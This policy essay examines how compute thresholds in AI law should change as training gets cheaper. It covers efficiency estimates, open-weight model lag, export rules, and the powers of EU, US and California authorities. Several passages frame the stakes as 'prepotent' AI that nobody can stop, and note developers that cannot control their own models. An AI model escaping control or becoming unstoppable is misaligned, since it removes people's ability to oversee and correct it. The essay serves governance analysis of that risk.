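Records of who rents computing can reveal a company's plans to officials and, if they leak, to competitors. A minimum size would keep ordinary customers out of the records, and the authority could give the remaining records the kind of confidentiality that the 2024 proposal offered. Some exemptions would also help, although the 2026 rule shows that an exempt arrangement can still be recorded. It requires no licence for computing used only to recommend products or content, but the supplier has to report the arrangement.

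Trade restrictions cost more than reporting does. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale calls the new limit notably low and expects it to affect more companies than the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have. That rule, which the government never enforced, would have let many foreign buyers receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Suppliers must now investigate their customers' customers and may lose sales while they wait for a licence. A capacity register needs the same information about customers but no licence, so it would avoid most of this cost.

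WilmerHale also doubts that the Commerce Department has the legal power to impose every part of the 2026 rule. The department had advised that selling computing as a service was not an export, and it had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access. It now says that some of the rentals had been illegal since 2023. Companies that relied on the earlier advice can obviously object, and a court might agree with them. A legislature that wants a lasting register of computing should explicitly give the authority that power.

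Even a complete record of hardware would miss a small group with a stolen model, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The best lead would probably come from the developer it was stolen from. A duty to report thefts of model parameters within hours would give investigators a chance to find the thieves before they adapted the model or passed it on.

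## Should the thresholds rise or fall as AI gets cheaper to build?

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers a different set of developers each year, because developers keep using more computing power and better methods keep reducing the amount that a given ability requires. Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold depends on which developers they want it to cover.

If a rule is meant only for the few developers with the most capable models, its threshold has to rise. As training runs grow, a fixed computing threshold covers more and more developers that are well behind the leaders. Other rules are meant for every group that could reach some fixed dangerous ability, and their threshold has to fall because better methods let groups reach that ability with less computing. If the largest training runs grow fivefold and methods become three times more efficient each year, the right values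 for the two thresholds move apart by a factor of 15 a year, so a single number can't serve both aims for long.

A rule about prepotent AI mainly needs a danger threshold, because a system that nobody can stop is just as unstoppable when another developer has a better one.

### How quickly methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute a given level of performance requires. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates this from how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. It fits a scaling law in which each parameter and each piece of data can count for more every year. The best fit implies that the compute required halves about every eight months, or falls roughly threefold each year. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and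 5.3-fold. The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out later advances such as training models to reason.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models across 38 tests. They assumed that

*C* = *k* · ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute brings, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. They estimated Δ*b* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, which gives about a sixfold fall each year. The weak point is *k*, which they took from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation alone gives a fourfold fall and the latest a 20-fold one. Across the three, the plausible range runs from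 no improvement at all to 50-fold.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates how quickly developers can match an existing result with less compute. For each level on an index of ten tests, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average. This catch-up rate matters most for a danger threshold because it determines how soon other developers can reproduce a dangerous ability.

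The catch-up figures are also the least stable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an overall estimate of a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, but its results for individual capability levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold. A commenter on the forum version called the method unreliable and pointed out that developers may tune newer models to the tests. Newer models also tend to use more compute to answer. In one of the post's comparisons, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba beat a predecessor that was 7.5 months older and had taken about ten times as much compute to train, but the newer model cost more to run.

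The author and the critic disagreed less than it seemed. The author expected the compute needed to match the model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to fall 20-fold in the year after its release, and the critic expected it to fall 13-fold.

### Better data and larger scale

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of this improvement may not come from new algorithms. Better data, including data that developers generate with stronger models, probably explain a large part of it. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A follower can learn from a stronger model this way only if it can obtain that model's outputs, so catching up with a model that a laboratory keeps to itself could take longer than the estimates suggest.

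Some methods also help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM networks. Transformers were about 6 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds for other methods, groups with little computing power gain less from progress than the leaders do, and a danger threshold should fall more slowly. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the results to frontier models is a huge extrapolation.

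The Epoch AI article's guess is that the compute required falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues' figure for methods shared across the field works out much lower, at roughly 2.3-fold a year, but it excludes the gains that companies keep to themselves.

### An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today

The table applies three of these rates to a hypothetical dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's prices for rented chips.

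| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years | Cost at the same chip prices | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.6 million | 25 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | $320,000 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | $17,000 | 10 months |

If the largest training runs also start at 10²⁶ FLOP and grow fivefold a year, they will reach 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three years. A threshold meant to cover only those runs would have to rise 125-fold in that time, while one meant to cover the dangerous ability would have to fall by a factor of 27 to about 4,100. A threshold left at 10²⁶ FLOP would by then cover more than the largest runs and miss smaller runs that could produce the dangerous ability.

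The calculation assumes that each rate stays constant for three years. This is doubtful for the fastest rates, since 60-fold a year would cut the cost of reproducing the ability to about $300. The calculation also assumes that gains on ordinary tests carry over to the dangerous ability, that they are equally large at every scale, and that every group can obtain the new methods and data. Leading developers now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, which should slow the others down. For the largest runs, fivefold growth a year is at the top of the usual estimates. Fourfold growth would take them to 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a pause like the one between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would keep them smaller still.

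Errors also compound over time. Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times a year becomes 8 to 125,000 times over three years, so nobody can responsibly set a danger threshold for 2029 today.

A threshold in dollars would have to fall even faster than one in FLOP, because chips get cheaper too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over three years, this would divide each cost in the table by about 2.8.

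Models with similar abilities can differ greatly in training compute. Epoch AI gives xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, a score of 147.4 on its capabilities index and a speculative training compute estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 is above every threshold now in law, while Kimi K2.5 is below all of them. The 86-fold difference in compute exaggerates general progress in training efficiency, because Grok 4 seems to have used its compute inefficiently. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly higher than both with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5.

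### How far behind are open-weight models?

Kimi K2.5 is also an open-weight model, so other groups can use its abilities without training a model themselves. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag may be longer for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the best open-weight model for cyberattack and defence skills, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concluded that the real lag is almost twice what public tests show. If so, a measured lag of four months could be nearly eight.

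At most of the rates in the table, even eight months is too short for the training compute needed for the ability to fall below Europe's threshold. Once somebody publishes a model with a dangerous ability, a threshold on training compute, however low, can no longer identify who has that ability. A falling threshold is therefore useful mainly for abilities that developers have kept out of open-weight models, and for finding developers that are about to publish an open-weight model with such an ability.

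### Leaders first, then everyone else

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better methods and chips to explain why cheaper AI doesn't simply let small groups overtake large ones. The access effect is that more groups can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each group can get more performance for the same money. They adapt this from an argument about data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020).

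In one scenario, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual all start out unable to build a model with some new ability. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches the ability first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the large investor has moved on to a more capable model. The leaders' growing budgets and unpublished methods widen their lead further.

Authorities should therefore watch the largest developers most closely, because new dangers will usually appear there first. Their findings give everyone else time to prepare, and Pilz and colleagues want governments to make these developers share them. Specialised models are an exception, because some could be dangerous with little compute. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train.

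For prepotent AI, the case for starting with the leaders is even stronger, because once a leading developer deploys a system that nobody can stop, it matters little which groups could have built one a year later. But if oversight works and the leader recognises the danger and holds back, better methods would continue to spread the ability to groups that may be less careful. More groups would gain it each year. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about a coordinated pause, which is easiest while few developers have the ability and gets harder as others catch up. A frontier threshold is therefore enough to find the first group that could build a prepotent system, but if that group refrains, the authority will need a danger threshold to find the rest.

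### What humanity can withstand

The level of ability that makes a system prepotent depends on humanity's defences, so it can change even if AI doesn't. Suppose that better defences multiply the compute needed to build an unstoppable system by *d* each year, and better methods divide it by *e*. The right danger threshold then changes each year by a factor of

*d*/*e*.

If *e* is 6 and defences don't improve, the threshold should fall 216-fold in three years. If defences double the requirement every year, it should fall only 27-fold, and if *d* were larger than *e*, it could rise. War or civil disorder lowers the threshold by weakening defences. A war that undid those three years of better defences would mean an immediate eightfold cut.

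Leading developers could help raise *d*, for instance by using their best models to find and repair software weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. They would also have enough computing power to run many more copies than an attacker could. Pilz and colleagues warn that this won't work everywhere. In biotechnology, even a much better model might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker one designed. Some defences would need access to sensitive networks or private messages, and a developer that can't control its best models can't safely rely on them for defence. Screening orders for synthetic DNA avoids these problems because it restricts access to the DNA an attacker needs, whatever model the attacker has.

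Nobody has measured *d*, and a developer could easily claim that defences have improved enough to justify a higher threshold. The authority should demand evidence for such claims, for example from exercises in which AI systems attack well-defended networks. It should be able to lower the threshold much more quickly than it can raise it, since a war could weaken defences within days.

### Who can change the numbers

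The European Commission has the broadest power. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, it must amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking into account developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does so through a delegated act, which changes a detail of a law without reopening the whole law. The wording allows the threshold to rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a danger threshold, but "the state of the art" suggests keeping up with the leading models, which means raising a frontier threshold.

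The Commission has been slow to use this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi described a worry that tens of models would soon exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, which is an argument for raising the threshold. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, models like Kimi K2.5 would fall even further below it, and the Commission could cover them only by using its power to designate individual models.

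According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, with the aim of covering the developers whose work poses catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds, so if a dangerous ability became cheap, Congress would have to pass another law to lower them. The bill has not become law, so no one has used this power.

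The California Department of Technology can only advise the legislature on changing the thresholds. It must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year, and it took public comments until June 2026. By law, it must assess whether the definitions still describe models "at the frontier" and "well-resourced" developers, so its review mostly concerns a frontier threshold. A yearly review may also be too slow for a danger threshold. If compute requirements fell 16-fold a year, an ability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at one review would need less than 10²⁵ by the next, before legislators had begun to act.

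### Define the ability or fix a number?

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado proposes replacing fixed compute thresholds with a definition based on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risks. Like Hooker, she argues that 10²⁶ FLOP has no strong technical basis. She cites Epoch AI's projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030. Many of them may pose no exceptional danger, while capable distilled models can stay below the threshold. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write the new definition and update it regularly.

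Such a definition would treat Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 alike, which is an advantage. But Maldonado also wants the category to stay small, and that may be impossible if a dangerous ability spreads. If 60 developers can build a model that helps to make a biological weapon, a rule about that danger has to cover all 60. She praises the AI Act for defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But under a purely relative definition, a dangerous model could leave the category without becoming any safer, because a more advanced one had appeared.

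Developers can apply a fixed compute threshold earlier and much more easily than a list of abilities, and others can verify it more easily. California's law tells the Department of Technology to prefer definitions with these qualities.

Legislators could keep the compute threshold and set it using tests of ability. Suppose tests first find a dangerous ability in a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The authority could require registration for runs above a tenth of that, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to allow for more efficient developers. It could also announce that it will divide the threshold by six each year, to 3.3 × 10²⁴ and then 5.6 × 10²³. Developers would know the figures in advance, and the authority could change the schedule if new evidence showed faster or slower progress. A separate threshold for frequent audits of the leading developers could rise as the largest training runs grow.

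A falling threshold eventually stops being useful, because by 10²³ FLOP it would cover far too many harmless groups. An ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²³ in about six years if efficiency improves threefold a year, in four years if it improves sixfold, and in two and a half if it improves 16-fold. Before then, governments would need defences that work even when they don't know who has the ability.
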